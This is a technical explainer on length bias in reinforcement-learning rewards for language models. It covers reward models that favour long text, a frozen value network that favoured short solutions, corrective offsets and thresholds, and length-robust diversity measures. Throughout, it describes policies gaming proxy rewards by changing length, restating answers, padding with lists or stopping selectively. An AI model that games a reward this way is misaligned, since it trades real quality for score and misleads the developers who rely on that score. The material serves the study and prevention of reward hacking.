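By this measure, a reward with no information about quality did as well as reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. It did slightly worse in direct comparisons with standard PPO, winning 48% of them on both WebGPT and RLCD and 43% on Stack.

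The last row of the table doesn't fit the idea that length alone explains the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary answer, while answers from PPO with length as the only reward won 56% of the time with only 118 tokens. So PPO changed something besides length. The paper doesn't settle what caused the difference, but perhaps a model that has learned to plan for a longer answer writes a more complete one, whereas the longest of eight samples often just rambles.

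The results also depend on what the reward model is for. When Singhal and colleagues trained one to recognise harmless answers, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, presumably because refusals are short and harmless. PPO on that score didn't lengthen the text, but it eventually made the text look strange, so this reward had exploitable features of its own.

Newer, larger models also write longer answers when trained against a reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports that answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens when the reward model stayed fixed during training. In a matched run that kept updating the reward model, answers grew only from 553 to 648 tokens and won 84% of direct comparisons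 with those from the fixed-reward-model run.

### A score that favoured short answers

Length can also move the other way. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began with ordinary PPO on mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With these rewards, the value network learns to estimate the probability that a solution will turn out correct. Developers normally discard this network after training, but Li and colleagues froze it and used its estimate at the last token as the score for further training, which no longer needed an answer key.

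The frozen network was good at judging solutions. It scored a correct solution higher than an incorrect one about 96% of the time, or 84% of the time when both were attempts at the same problem.

Its scores also fell steeply with length. Over 16,384 solutions, the mean score was 0.88 for the shortest tenth and 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of that drop was justified, since the share of correct solutions fell from 0.92 to 0.14 over the same range. Solutions often run long because the model has not found a working approach. But the mean score also fell with length among correct solutions, from 0.92 to 0.61 even excluding those that reached the limit, and among incorrect ones, from 0.37 to 0.17. For solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the correlation between score and length was −0.43.

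When Li and colleagues ran PPO on the raw score, the model stopped reasoning, and its solutions shrank by 73% within 100 steps. Over that period, the amount by which the average score exceeded the true share of correct solutions grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Accuracy on held-out problems had fallen by 17 percentage points at step 100 and by 32 points at step 230.

### Length offsets

The remedy has two parts, and the first removes the effect of length without removing the information that long solutions are more often wrong. It works like this:

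1. Sample 512 solutions from the policy and check them against the answer key. Here 53.5% were correct.
2. Sort them by length into ten equal groups.
3. In each group, take the mean score of the correct solutions and subtract the mean for all correct solutions. Do the same for the incorrect ones.
4. Average the two differences. This is the group's *offset*, written b(L) for a solution of length L.
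5. During training, subtract b(L) from each solution's score.

Short solutions have a positive offset, so subtracting it lowers their score, while long ones have a negative offset and gain some. Step 3 has to make the comparison separately within correct and incorrect solutions. If the offsets came from all the solutions together, subtracting them would give short and long solutions the same average score, even though 92% of the shortest were correct and only 14% of those at the limit were.

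The correction is imperfect because it applies the same offset to correct and incorrect solutions, which can't be told apart during training. The score drops more steeply with length among correct solutions, so an offset based on the average of the two slopes corrects them too little and corrects incorrect solutions too much. After the correction, the correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones, so a policy could now raise its score by making its wrong solutions longer.

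### Four strengths of correction

Li and colleagues trained four policies on the corrected score to see what effect its remaining dependence on length would have. One run used no offsets, two followed the offset curve up to a certain length and held the offset constant beyond it, and one used the full curve. They refitted the offsets for these runs using only finished solutions.

The strength of each correction is the variation in its offsets as a percentage of the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions, both measured within groups of eight solutions to the same problem. The full curve has a strength of 56%, so that figure doesn't mean that 44% of the bias was left.

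Accuracy is the percentage of correct solutions over eight attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The starting policy scored 21.2%.

| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
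| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The solutions got shorter with no correction and longer with the full correction. The size of the offsets helps explain the reversal. They ranged from +0.108 for the shortest solutions to −0.129 for the longest, so the correction favored the longest solutions over the shortest by 0.237 points. The average gap between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem was 0.256. Where the frozen network's own scores didn't fall with length as much as the offsets implied, writing more raised the score nearly as much as getting the answer right.

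Linear interpolation between the middle two runs suggests that a strength of about 20% would have kept length steady. A developer could find that number only from trial runs like these four, and it might stop working as the policy changes.

The run with the full correction peaked at 29.2, above the 25.0 peak of PPO with the real answer key, and then collapsed. By the end, 97% of its solutions were hitting the limit of 5,120 tokens. The solutions were still intelligible, and word-for-word repetition stayed around 1%, but the model kept restating its answer. The average solution stated it 1.8 times at the start of training and 68 times at step 250. Across checkpoints, accuracy correlated much more strongly with the number of times the answer was stated (−0.87) than with length (−0.51). The average score stayed close to the true share of correct solutions throughout, so a developer who compared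 only those two numbers would have missed the problem.

### The threshold

The second part of the remedy turns the corrected score into a yes or no:

reward = 1 if v − b(L) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the frozen network's score and τ is a cut-off. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.5215 so that the share of solutions scoring above it matched the share that were correct in the sample of 512. The resulting yes-or-no labels agreed with the answer key on 93.4% of the sample.

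If the policy raises a solution's corrected score from 0.80 to 0.90 by changing its length, the continuous reward rises by 0.10, but the yes-or-no reward stays at 1. With the yes-or-no reward, a change in length can raise the reward only for solutions near the cut-off. Most solutions aren't near it, because the network tends to score correct ones close to 1 and incorrect ones close to 0.

The threshold alone doesn't keep length stable. In a run with a threshold of 0.6 and no offsets, solutions still shrank by 20% in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. Using both the threshold and offsets, Li and colleagues trained three policies for 310 to 378 steps, and average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. The offsets in those runs were stronger than in any of the four runs above, at 91%, so the threshold must have kept the remaining dependence on length from having much effect.

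The three runs peaked at 25.7 on average, 3.5 points below the best continuous run, but finished at 21.2 instead of 16.2. The gap between the peaks is about one AIME problem, which is worth 3.3 points, and a peak partly reflects luck because it is the highest of many noisy evaluations. After Li and colleagues adjusted for that luck, the continuous run still peaked higher, at 25.7 compared with 21.4 to 22.7 for the three runs.

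With the threshold in place, the policy still found wrong solutions that the frozen network scored highly, but it did so slowly and no longer relied on a large change in length. The share of solutions that earned the reward exceeded the share that were correct by at most 1 percentage point at the start and by about 5 points at step 300.

### Which way length moves

The preference reward models gave higher scores to long text and the frozen value network gave higher scores to short text. In each case PPO mostly changed length in the direction that raised the score, as the covariance result predicts, so "PPO makes models verbose" is a poor summary of the evidence. Both biases probably came from real patterns in the training data. Raters chose the longer answer slightly more often in the reward models' data, and long solutions were usually wrong in the value network's data. Each network's scores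 then depended on length even where length carried no information about quality.

Correcting a length bias can create the opposite bias. The full set of offsets turned a pressure to shorten into a pressure to lengthen, and balancing the Stack data produced answers shorter than the original model's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds signs of over-correction in newer reward models trained to have no length bias. A developer who removes a preference for long answers should therefore check for a new preference for short ones.

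Li and colleagues ran each strength of correction only once, on a single four-billion-parameter model, and stopped the runs at different points. The run with no correction lasted 87 steps and the run with full correction lasted 257, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable, though their directions are clear enough. The 73% drop came from an older pair of networks with a higher length limit. With the later pair, training on the uncorrected score shortened solutions by 35%.

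The training also did very little to limit how far these policies drifted. Li and colleagues used no KL penalty and made only one update per batch. With a single update, the new and old policies are identical when the gradient is computed, so PPO's clip has no effect. A KL penalty would probably have slowed the drift, as it did for the summaries that grew to 220 tokens without one. Singhal and colleagues used a KL penalty in their main runs, but length still grew.

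The four runs also don't show whether longer solutions were better or worse. Changing the strength of the correction changed length and accuracy together, and Li and colleagues say they can't separate the two. The same run had both the highest peak and the lowest finish.

The offsets are also harder to use in practice for ordinary prose, because they depend on comparing equally correct solutions. In mathematics, a developer can identify these with an answer key. For text that has no answer key, such as an explanation of why bread rises, the developer would first need another way to find short and long texts of equal quality.

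## Testing a feature for dependence on length

When a score is built from explicit features, a developer can often predict from a feature's formula how its value will change as text gets longer. A few hundred texts are enough to check the prediction before training.

### How common features behave as text grows

The table compares a 60-word text with a 240-word text of the same quality. Both have 15 words per sentence and average one error per 60 words. Their sentence ratings are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, and each sentence has a 10% chance of covering any given item on a checklist. These figures are invented.

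| Kind of feature | Example | 60 words | 240 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count or sum | Errors | 1 | 4 |
| Rate or average | Errors per 100 words | 1.7 (standard deviation 1.7) | 1.7 (standard deviation 0.8) |
| Share of distinct words | Type-token ratio | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Best sentence | Highest rating | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Worst sentence | Lowest rating | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Coverage | Share of checklist items mentioned | 34% | 81% |
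| Precision | Share of phrases found in a reference text | 60% | 60% |

Of the 20 features Hamidieh and colleagues used, 17 are rates or averages, such as the shares of nouns, verbs and second-person pronouns, the mean sentence length and the number of code markers per 100 words. Only one is a count, the number of paragraphs with at least ten words, and a policy can raise it by writing more or by splitting existing paragraphs. The other two are the type-token ratio and the share of distinct word pairs. Standardising these features doesn't remove their dependence on length, because it uses the same mean and standard deviation for texts of every length.

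Even if a rate has the same average at every length, it varies more among short texts, so rewarding it can still shorten text when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose the whole score is −0.1 times the errors per 100 words, and the reference policy writes 60 or 240 words with equal probability and the same expected error rate. At β = 1, the optimal policy still writes each length about half the time. At β = 0.1, it writes the short text 63% of the time, and the mean length falls from 150 words to 126. A rate can also change over the course of a text. The share of second-person pronouns may be highest in an opening line that addresses the reader, so a policy can raise it by ending the text after that line.

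For the type-token ratio, the fall with length follows from the definition. If we join texts A and B,

ratio of AB = weighted average of the two ratios − (distinct words they share) / (total words)

The average is weighted by the lengths of the two texts, so the ratio of the joined text can never exceed it. The two are equal only if A and B have no words in common, which is almost impossible in ordinary prose. In the table, the ratio drops by about 14% with each doubling of length. This trend can't hold below about 17 words, where it would put the ratio above 1. The share of distinct word pairs falls for the same reason, but more slowly, because fewer pairs recur.

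A longer text has more sentences, so its best and worst sentences are more extreme on average. If n ratings are drawn independently and uniformly from a range, the highest lies on average n/(n + 1) of the way up it. Coverage also rises with length. If each sentence independently has probability p of mentioning an item, n sentences mention it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The rise in coverage may be deserved, since an explanation of bread that covers yeast, gluten and heat is more complete than one that covers only yeast.

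### Short and long texts that scored too well

Precision is the same for both texts in the table, but a short text can reach 100% far more easily by including only what is sure to match. Researchers in machine translation dealt with this problem in 2002, when they designed BLEU, which measures how many of a translation's words and short phrases appear in human translations. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, describes the score as precision multiplied by a brevity penalty that "acts like a cheating detector". For a translation of c words and a reference of r words, the penalty is

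1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

A five-word fragment copied from a 20-word reference has perfect precision, but the penalty cuts its score to 0.05. Long translations get no such penalty, because extra words that match nothing already lower precision.

This correction can still favor a shorter translation when there are several references, because the original definition takes r from the reference closest in length to the translation. If the references have 8 and 12 words, an 11-word translation is closest to the 12-word one, and its penalty is 0.91. Cutting the translation to 9 words makes the 8-word reference the closest, which removes the penalty.

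*Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient* (Ding and Soricut, 2017) shows that a score that looks safe on finished texts can still reward stopping early when it is applied word by word. Ding and Soricut trained models to write headlines and image captions, using an average of ROUGE scores, which combine precision with recall (the share of the reference that the text reproduces). Their method builds a text one word at a time, taking into account how much each possible next word would add to the score. In their example, the text so far is "a street" and five words of the reference are still unused, yet the end token gives the largest immediate gain. They attribute this to the greedy choice of one word at a time, and they subtract 1 whenever a text ends before it reaches the reference's length. A developer who trains on such word-by-word gains should test them as well as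 the final score.

A score that includes precision can still favour long answers, as with the emotion lists in *AffectGPT-RL*. The metric is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Adding synonyms does not lower the score because the metric merges them first, and even guessing a different emotion often raises the expected score. If the correct answer has two emotions and the model has named one of them, its F1 is 0.67. A second guess raises this to 1 if it is right and lowers it to 0.5 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one in three.

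*AffectGPT-RL* tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a smaller number the further the list exceeds the true number of emotions. All three stopped the overlong answers, and the test score fell from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. Some of this small drop may not be a real loss, since overlong lists were inflating that score. The mildest penalty divides the logarithm of the true number of emotions by the logarithm of the number named. It is flawed when there is only one true emotion, because the numerator is then zero and naming two emotions earns nothing.

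*ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports a checklist reward that favoured short text, although a checklist would normally favour long text too. A one-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO to write abstracts of biology papers with eight specified attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the type of data. Another model read each abstract and identified the same eight attributes, and the reward was the share that matched the specification.

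Real abstracts in the dataset average about 300 tokens, but during training the policy began to write one-sentence summaries. A single sentence about memory in fruit-fly larvae matched all eight requested attributes. The reward scored each attribute separately and had no term for detail or completeness, so once every attribute matched, more text could only lower the reward. The fruit-fly request, for example, required that the abstract mention no specific disease, and each extra sentence was another chance to mention one.

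Hu and colleagues then added a second objective, which trained the policy to imitate the best of nine sampled abstracts for each order. The policy matched the attributes about as well as before, and its writing stayed much closer to real abstracts.

### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The formula gives a first guess at how a feature will behave, but the details of a scorer can reverse it, as the fruit-fly abstract shows. The five checks below test the guess on actual text. They are best run on each feature as well as on the total, because a feature that favours long text can hide one that favours short text.

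Start by cutting long texts at several lengths, always at the end of a sentence so that the cut itself doesn't create errors. Here is the 240-word explanation of why bread rises, scored as before by variety + sentence quality − 0.1 × errors:

| Words kept | Variety | Sentence quality | Errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 120 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 180 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.99 |
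| 240 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 4 | 0.85 |

Cutting three quarters of the explanation raises the score by half a point. Cutting text is a good way to detect features based on counts, type-token ratios or extremes. It is less informative about coverage, which should fall when half the explanation is missing. Openings also differ from the rest of a text, so it helps to score passages from the middle and end as well.

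The next test is to append text that adds nothing. If the score rises, the feature has a problem, because padding doesn't improve a text, but a fall may be correct. Repeating the whole 60-word explanation cuts variety from 0.75 to 0.38 and the bread score from 1.35 to 0.88, so the score seems well protected against padding.

But exact repetition is the only kind of padding that the type-token ratio is sure to detect. Suppose we instead append two sentences that list kinds of bread, with 30 words in all, 27 of them new to the text. Variety rises to 0.80. If the new sentences contain no errors, the score rises to 1.38, even if they rate 0.65, slightly below the others. The ratio falls as ordinary text gets longer, but a list of names can raise it, so a policy trained on this score might learn to write less or to write lists. A developer should test several kinds of filler, including some with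 new vocabulary, though a policy may well find filler that nobody thought to test.

Joining two texts of equal quality gives the cleanest comparison for a feature defined by a formula, because we know what value to expect. The joined text's count is the sum of the two counts, its rate is the weighted average of the two rates, and its best-sentence score is the higher of the two scores. Take two 60-word explanations by the same writer, one about bread and one about cakes. Each has 45 distinct words and one error, and 13 of the words appear in both. The joined text has 77 distinct words out of 120, for a variety of 0.64, and two errors. It scores 1.14, while each half scored 1.35. Lower variety accounts for 0.11 of the 0.21 difference, and the additional error accounts for 0.10.

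This check is less useful when another model does the scoring, because two explanations joined together have two introductions and no transition, and a good judge should score that lower. Joining is also a poor test of spread. Errors per 100 words would pass easily, since the joined text has the same rate as its halves, yet that feature can still shorten text when β is small.

You can find differences in spread by sampling several answers to each prompt from the reference policy, grouping them by length, and plotting the mean and standard deviation of the score in each group. Pooling different prompts can hide the effect of length, so it helps to subtract each prompt's mean score first, as Hamidieh and colleagues do.

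They also fitted centred scores, though to estimate how to combine trained policies, and their results give some idea of how much data this takes. About 100 prompts with four answers each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of 323, while 25 prompts gave noticeably worse ones. Estimating spread generally takes more data than estimating a mean, so 100 prompts is probably a minimum here.

In the plot for the bread score, errors per 100 words would have the same mean at 60 and 240 words but twice the standard deviation at 60. The average sentence rating has the same weakness, but it is less severe. If ratings range evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, their average has a standard deviation of 0.06 over 4 sentences and 0.03 over 16. At β = 0.1, this difference in spread gives the short text an advantage of only about 13%.

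A plot of this kind also works for a reward model, which has no formula to inspect. But it can't cover lengths that the reference policy never writes, and it confuses length with quality. Suppose the policy's longer explanations have an average sentence rating of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the short ones. The plot would make the sentence quality feature look sensitive to length, even though it is correctly measuring better sentences.

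The remaining check is therefore to repeat the plot with short and long texts that people, or a model other than the scorer, have rated equal in quality. If sentence quality now averages 0.70 at both lengths, the earlier slope came from a real difference in the writing. Variety and the error count would still differ between lengths, so those features need to be rewritten.

This test comes closest to the definition of length-independence, but it depends on the judge. Suppose a judge rates long texts 0.1 too high. If this judge gives a long text and a short one the same rating, the long text is really 0.1 worse. A perfectly accurate feature will score it 0.1 lower and seem to favour short text, so the developer might change a feature that had nothing wrong with it. The cutting and joining checks are therefore worth keeping even when ratings are available, because they don't depend on anyone's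 judgement of whole texts.

### A reward with a peak at 50 words

A medical reward from 2026 combines two features that pull in opposite directions. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, used PPO to make a seven-billion-parameter model write longer and better-organised answers to medical questions. For an answer of n words, their reward is the sum of four terms:

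- min(n/50, 1), which rises until the answer has 50 words
- the number of distinct words divided by n
- 0.3 if the answer contains a full stop, comma, exclamation mark or question mark
- −0.3 if the answer has fewer than five words

The total can't go below 0.01. Nothing in it depends on whether the medical advice is right, as Mishra and colleagues point out.

We can see which lengths this favours if we assume that variety falls with length, as in the bread example, and that every answer has some punctuation.

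| Words | Length term | Variety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1.78 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.87 |

The reward peaks at 50 words. Up to that point, each added word raises the length term by 0.02, which easily outweighs the usual loss of variety. Even repeating a word raises the reward: in a 45-word answer with a variety of 0.8, it lowers the variety term by only 0.017. Beyond 50 words, the length term is constant, so the reward falls as variety falls. At β = 0.5, the value Mishra and colleagues used at the start of training, the optimal policy makes a 50-word answer 1.8 times as likely as a 30-word one and 1.5 times as likely as a 200-word one, if all three were equally likely before training.

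However, a list of 50 or more different symptoms with no word repeated would earn the maximum reward of 2.3, more than ordinary prose would.

On 100 test prompts, the average answer grew from 34.2 tokens before training to 62.8 after it, and from 2.1 sentences to 4.6. This increase fits the table, since the model started well below 50. The paper doesn't specify whether these tokens are whole words, as in the reward, or the smaller units that the model reads, in which case 62.8 tokens would be about 50 words.

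The share of distinct words also rose, from 0.42 to 0.55, although longer answers normally lower it. Training evidently changed the vocabulary as well as the length, as one would expect from a reward with a term for each.

The reported rewards don't match the published formula, so the training code may have differed from it. Under the formula, any 34-word answer with a full stop scores at least 0.98, and only an empty answer can score the minimum of 0.01. But Mishra and colleagues report rewards that clustered around 0.01 early in training and later averaged about 0.5. They give the top of the range as roughly 1.3, a point below the formula's maximum.

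It is also hard to tell whether the answers improved. Mishra and colleagues compared answers to five prompts and found that the longer ones had more structure and more often explained when to seek urgent care. They had no clinicians rate the answers and didn't measure accuracy. They wanted longer explanations and used length as a rough sign of completeness, but the reward would have been just as high for 50 words of varied, mistaken advice.

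The same reward would probably shorten a model's answers if they started at 200 words. A developer who tested it only at 100 and 200 words would conclude that it favours short text, but would conclude the reverse after testing only at 20 and 30. The test therefore needs to include texts much shorter and much longer than the reference policy usually writes.

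## Building features that length cannot raise

If a feature fails one of these tests, a developer can drop it, rewrite it, or take control of length away from the policy.

### Dropping a feature or dividing it by length

Dropping the error count from the bread score removes 0.3 of the 0.5-point gap between the 60-word text and the 240-word text. But then nothing in the score discourages errors, unless the model that rates sentences gives lower ratings to those with errors. Dropping a feature makes most sense when another feature measures much the same thing.

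One way to keep the error feature is to turn the count into a rate. Both texts have 1.7 errors per 100 words. With this rate in place of the raw count, they score 1.28 and 1.08, and the remaining gap of 0.20 comes entirely from variety.

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compares 18 language models by how often they use seventeen stock constructions, including "delve" and the em dash, per 1,000 words. A construction generally scores 0 if a model uses it no more often than people did before ChatGPT, and 100 if the model uses it at least three times as often. The benchmark scores length separately. Each task sets a word range, and a text of n words that exceeds the upper limit u has an inflation of n/u − 1. For example, a 300-word reply with a 200-word limit has an inflation of 0.5. With raw counts instead of rates, a long text would lose points for its length twice, once directly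 and once through the extra constructions it had room for.

These formulas would need changes before anyone trained on them. The length score doesn't penalise texts below the range, so a policy could avoid stock phrases by writing very little. A few extreme texts can also dominate the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median text was 28% under its limit, but it had the worst length score, 19.2, because of three replies of more than 2,100 words to a task that asked for 25 to 70. Capping each text's inflation before averaging would have reduced that score to 8.3.

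Roongta and colleagues also point out that averaging the rates of separate texts gives short texts extra weight. Suppose a 50-word text has one em dash and a 950-word text has none. The two rates average 10 per 1,000 words, but the rate for all the words together is 1 per 1,000. Reinforcement learning averages scores over texts, so rates used as rewards have the same bias.

Some scores can't be converted into rates. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) notes that ratings from a language-model judge cannot be reliably normalised for length, and controls length during training instead.

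Variety is already divided by length and still falls as texts grow. Bestgen, in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts* (2024), lists several formulas that try to correct for this. Here are two of them applied to the bread texts, with V for the number of distinct words and N for the total:

| Formula | 60 words | 240 words |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, V/N | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Guiraud's R, V/√N | 5.8 | 8.5 |
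| Herdan's C, log V / log N | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Guiraud's formula overcorrects for length, so a policy could raise the score by writing more. Herdan's formula comes closer but still favours the short text. Dividing by N to the power 0.78 would make these two texts equal, but the right power would differ for another writer. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* finds that vocabulary growth does not appear to follow any simple law, so no single formula is likely to work for every text.

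### Fixed windows

The moving-average type-token ratio avoids the problem by always measuring the same number of words. For a window of n words and a text of N words, there are m = N − n + 1 window positions. If Vᵢ is the number of distinct words in window i, then

MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₘ) / (n · m)

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 votes from a French website where users compare two anonymous chatbot answers. The type-token ratio measured with a 50-word window had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with length in these answers. An answer one standard deviation higher on this measure had 16.8% better odds of winning, while an answer one standard deviation higher on the plain type-token ratio had 26.3% worse odds. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading the negative figure as evidence that users dislike varied vocabulary, because the plain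 ratio also reflects length.

They had to exclude the 4.9% of answers that were shorter than the window. A reward has to give such texts some score, and using the plain ratio of the whole text would make the score depend on length again. If variety falls with length as in the bread example, a 20-word text would score 0.96, compared with about 0.78 for a typical 50-word window, so the policy could gain by stopping at 20 words. Scoring such texts zero avoids this but also sets a minimum length.

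A moving window also misses repetition when the repeated passages are too far apart to fit in one window. Repeating the 60-word bread explanation halved the plain ratio, but it hardly changes the moving average, because no 50-word window contains the same passage twice. If another feature favours long text, repetition could then increase the total reward. Developers who use a moving window should therefore add a separate check for repeated passages.

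Words near the beginning and end of a text also count for less, because fewer windows contain them. Bestgen, in *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, shows this with an artificial 200-word text in which 48 words occur once each and one word fills the other 152 places. With a 50-word window, MATTR is 0.338 when the 48 words are in the middle and 0.176 when they are all at one end. This effect is unrelated to text length, but a policy could raise its score by moving unusual words towards the middle.

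Cutting the text into separate 50-word blocks gives every word in a block the same weight, but leaves any remainder unscored, such as the last 49 words of a 99-word text. Another measure, MTLD, is the average number of words before a text's type-token ratio drops to 0.72. Roongta and colleagues considered it for their benchmark, expecting low diversity to be a sign of stock writing, but all 18 models scored higher than the human texts in all four kinds of writing. They suspect that length explains part of the gap, since the human texts included tweets and short chat messages.

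All these measures depend on an arbitrary setting. In three sets of essays and monologues by learners of English, Bestgen found that reducing every text to a common length solved the length problem, but the results depended on the length he chose. A developer should therefore try several window sizes and check that they rank texts similarly.

### Comparing a text with others of its length

Another approach keeps the feature but scores each text against others of the same length. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) collected 800,000 short stories from two language models and grouped them by word count. For each word count, they found the cutoffs on a diversity measure that divide the stories into ten equal groups, or deciles. A new story's score is its decile among stories of the same length. Two bread texts with variety of 0.75 and 0.55 would get the same score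 if each were typical for its length.

A table of deciles corrects any feature for length, whether length raises or lowers it, without anyone having to find the right formula. For example, *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that measures which average the meaning of a whole text can understate the diversity of long ones, and Deshpande and colleagues mention a measure of meaning that favours longer texts. The table corrects for both.

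The table requires a lot of text because it must cover every length the policy might write, including lengths that were rare before training. Deciles are also coarse, so once a text is in the top tenth, further improvement doesn't raise its score. And if the longer texts in the table are also better written, the comparison removes a legitimate advantage. Li and colleagues therefore calculated their offsets separately for correct and incorrect solutions.

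Deshpande and colleagues used the deciles only to evaluate models. For training, they paired stories of similar length and taught a model to prefer the more diverse story in each pair, using a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward. When they selected pairs by an existing method that ignored length, the preferred stories were about 50 words shorter on average. Limiting the difference in length to five words reduced the average gap to 1.35 words.

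The trained models still wrote longer stories than before. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that too many of the selected pairs consisted of two long stories. If so, matching lengths within pairs isn't enough, and the mix of lengths across pairs matters too.

### Scoring a sample of fixed size

A developer can also score the same number of words from every text. For vocabulary, this doesn't require any actual sampling. If a word occurs f times in a text of N words, the chance that a random sample of n words contains it is

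1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding these chances over all the distinct words and dividing by n gives the expected type-token ratio of the sample, a measure called HD-D. The usual sample size is 42. Unlike a moving window, HD-D gives every word the same weight and detects repetition at any distance, and Bestgen recommends it over the moving average for judging a text as a whole.

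However, random sampling mixes words from different topics, so 42 words drawn from a long text may cover a dozen subjects, while 42 words from a short text all concern the same one. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* applied random sampling to Donald Trump's 8,064 words in the first presidential debate of 2024. Around the middle of the debate, the formula predicted over 10% more distinct words than Trump had used by then. The same bias appeared in nearly every natural text and always favoured longer texts. A policy could therefore raise HD-D by adding paragraphs on new subjects.

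This seems to contradict Bestgen's finding that such measures don't depend on length, but the two tests vary length in different ways. Bestgen compared whole texts with versions he had shortened by deleting words throughout, which leaves the mix of topics much the same. A policy that writes longer texts will often move on to new topics, so its output is closer to the debate, and the bias is a concern for training.

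Scoring an unbroken section keeps topics together. *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity* (2024) examines a proposal to count the distinct words in a fixed-length section from the middle of each text. If the section's position is fixed during training, the policy can learn to write well there and pad everywhere else. Choosing the section at random prevents this but makes the score noisier, because the same text can score high or low depending on where the section falls.

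### Controlling the length itself

The remaining options leave the feature unchanged and restrict the policy's choice of length. A minimum length is the easier one to add. The developer can block the end token until the text has enough words, or give shorter texts a fixed low score. Both methods stop the policy from exploiting very short texts, where rates and averages are least reliable. But some prompts need only a short answer. If a model has to write 200 words when asked for the capital of France, most of them will be padding.

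It is also possible to choose the length before the policy starts writing. Schmidt and Hofmann (2020), in *BERT as a Teacher*, trained a model to produce sentences resembling those in a large collection of books. They wanted sentences of varying length, but a single sentence doesn't show whether a model's lengths vary in the right way. They therefore drew a target length l from the lengths in the training data and gave it to the policy as an input:

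p(text) = Σ p(l) · p(text | l)

Training could change only the second factor. The program cut off sentences that ran past the target length and filled out those that stopped early with a symbol that never occurs in the training data. Both made the result look unlike real sentences, so the reward fell without a separate length penalty. Schmidt and Hofmann trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, but the idea doesn't depend on the algorithm. The 24-token continuations of Ziegler and colleagues are the special case where every target length is the same.

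When targets are set externally, a score can depend on length without giving the policy any reason to write more or less. External targets do add noise, because a text may score well only because it received a favourable target. A value network that also takes the target as an input can learn to predict that part of the score, which removes it from the advantage.

The main drawback is that the policy can no longer adapt the length to the question. Targets drawn from one overall distribution would sometimes assign 300 words to a yes-or-no question. If prompts need different amounts of detail, the developer would have to draw each target from the lengths of good answers to similar prompts. The policy also has to learn to finish its text within the target length, or many texts will end mid-sentence.

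### How a policy can still exploit an average

A policy can exploit an average even if its expected value is the same at every length. It can take advantage of the greater variation in averages among short texts, or it can stop when a text happens to have started well.

**Spread.** Let the noise in each token's value have a standard deviation of 2, independent of the other tokens. An average over n tokens then has a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is 0.4 for 25 tokens and 0.1 for 400. Under the optimal-policy formula, the probability of each length is multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) at that length. For normally distributed scores with mean m and standard deviation s, that average is

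exp( m/β + s² / (2β²) )

The mean is the same at both lengths and cancels. At β = 0.1, the other term is 8 for the short texts and 0.5 for the long ones, so the short length gains by a factor of e^7.5, or about 1,800. If the two lengths were equally likely before training, the results are:

| β | Factor in favour of 25 tokens | Share of short texts | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% | 205 |
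| 0.2 | 6.5 | 87% | 75 |
| 0.1 | 1,800 | 99.9% | 25 |

The bottom row probably overstates what a real run would do. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's short texts score four standard deviations above the mean on average. Only about 1 in 30,000 of the original short texts scores that high, so training may never find enough of them. At β = 0.2, the average is two standard deviations above the mean, which about 1 in 44 of the original short texts reaches, so the factor of 6.5 is much more believable.

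**Selective stopping.** Now suppose each sentence is good with probability one half, and the score is the share of good sentences. The policy can't improve its sentences, but it can recognise a good one. It stops after one sentence if that sentence is good, and otherwise writes three. Half its texts score 1. The others start with a bad sentence followed by two that are good half the time, so they score 1/3 on average. The expected score is

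½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = ⅔

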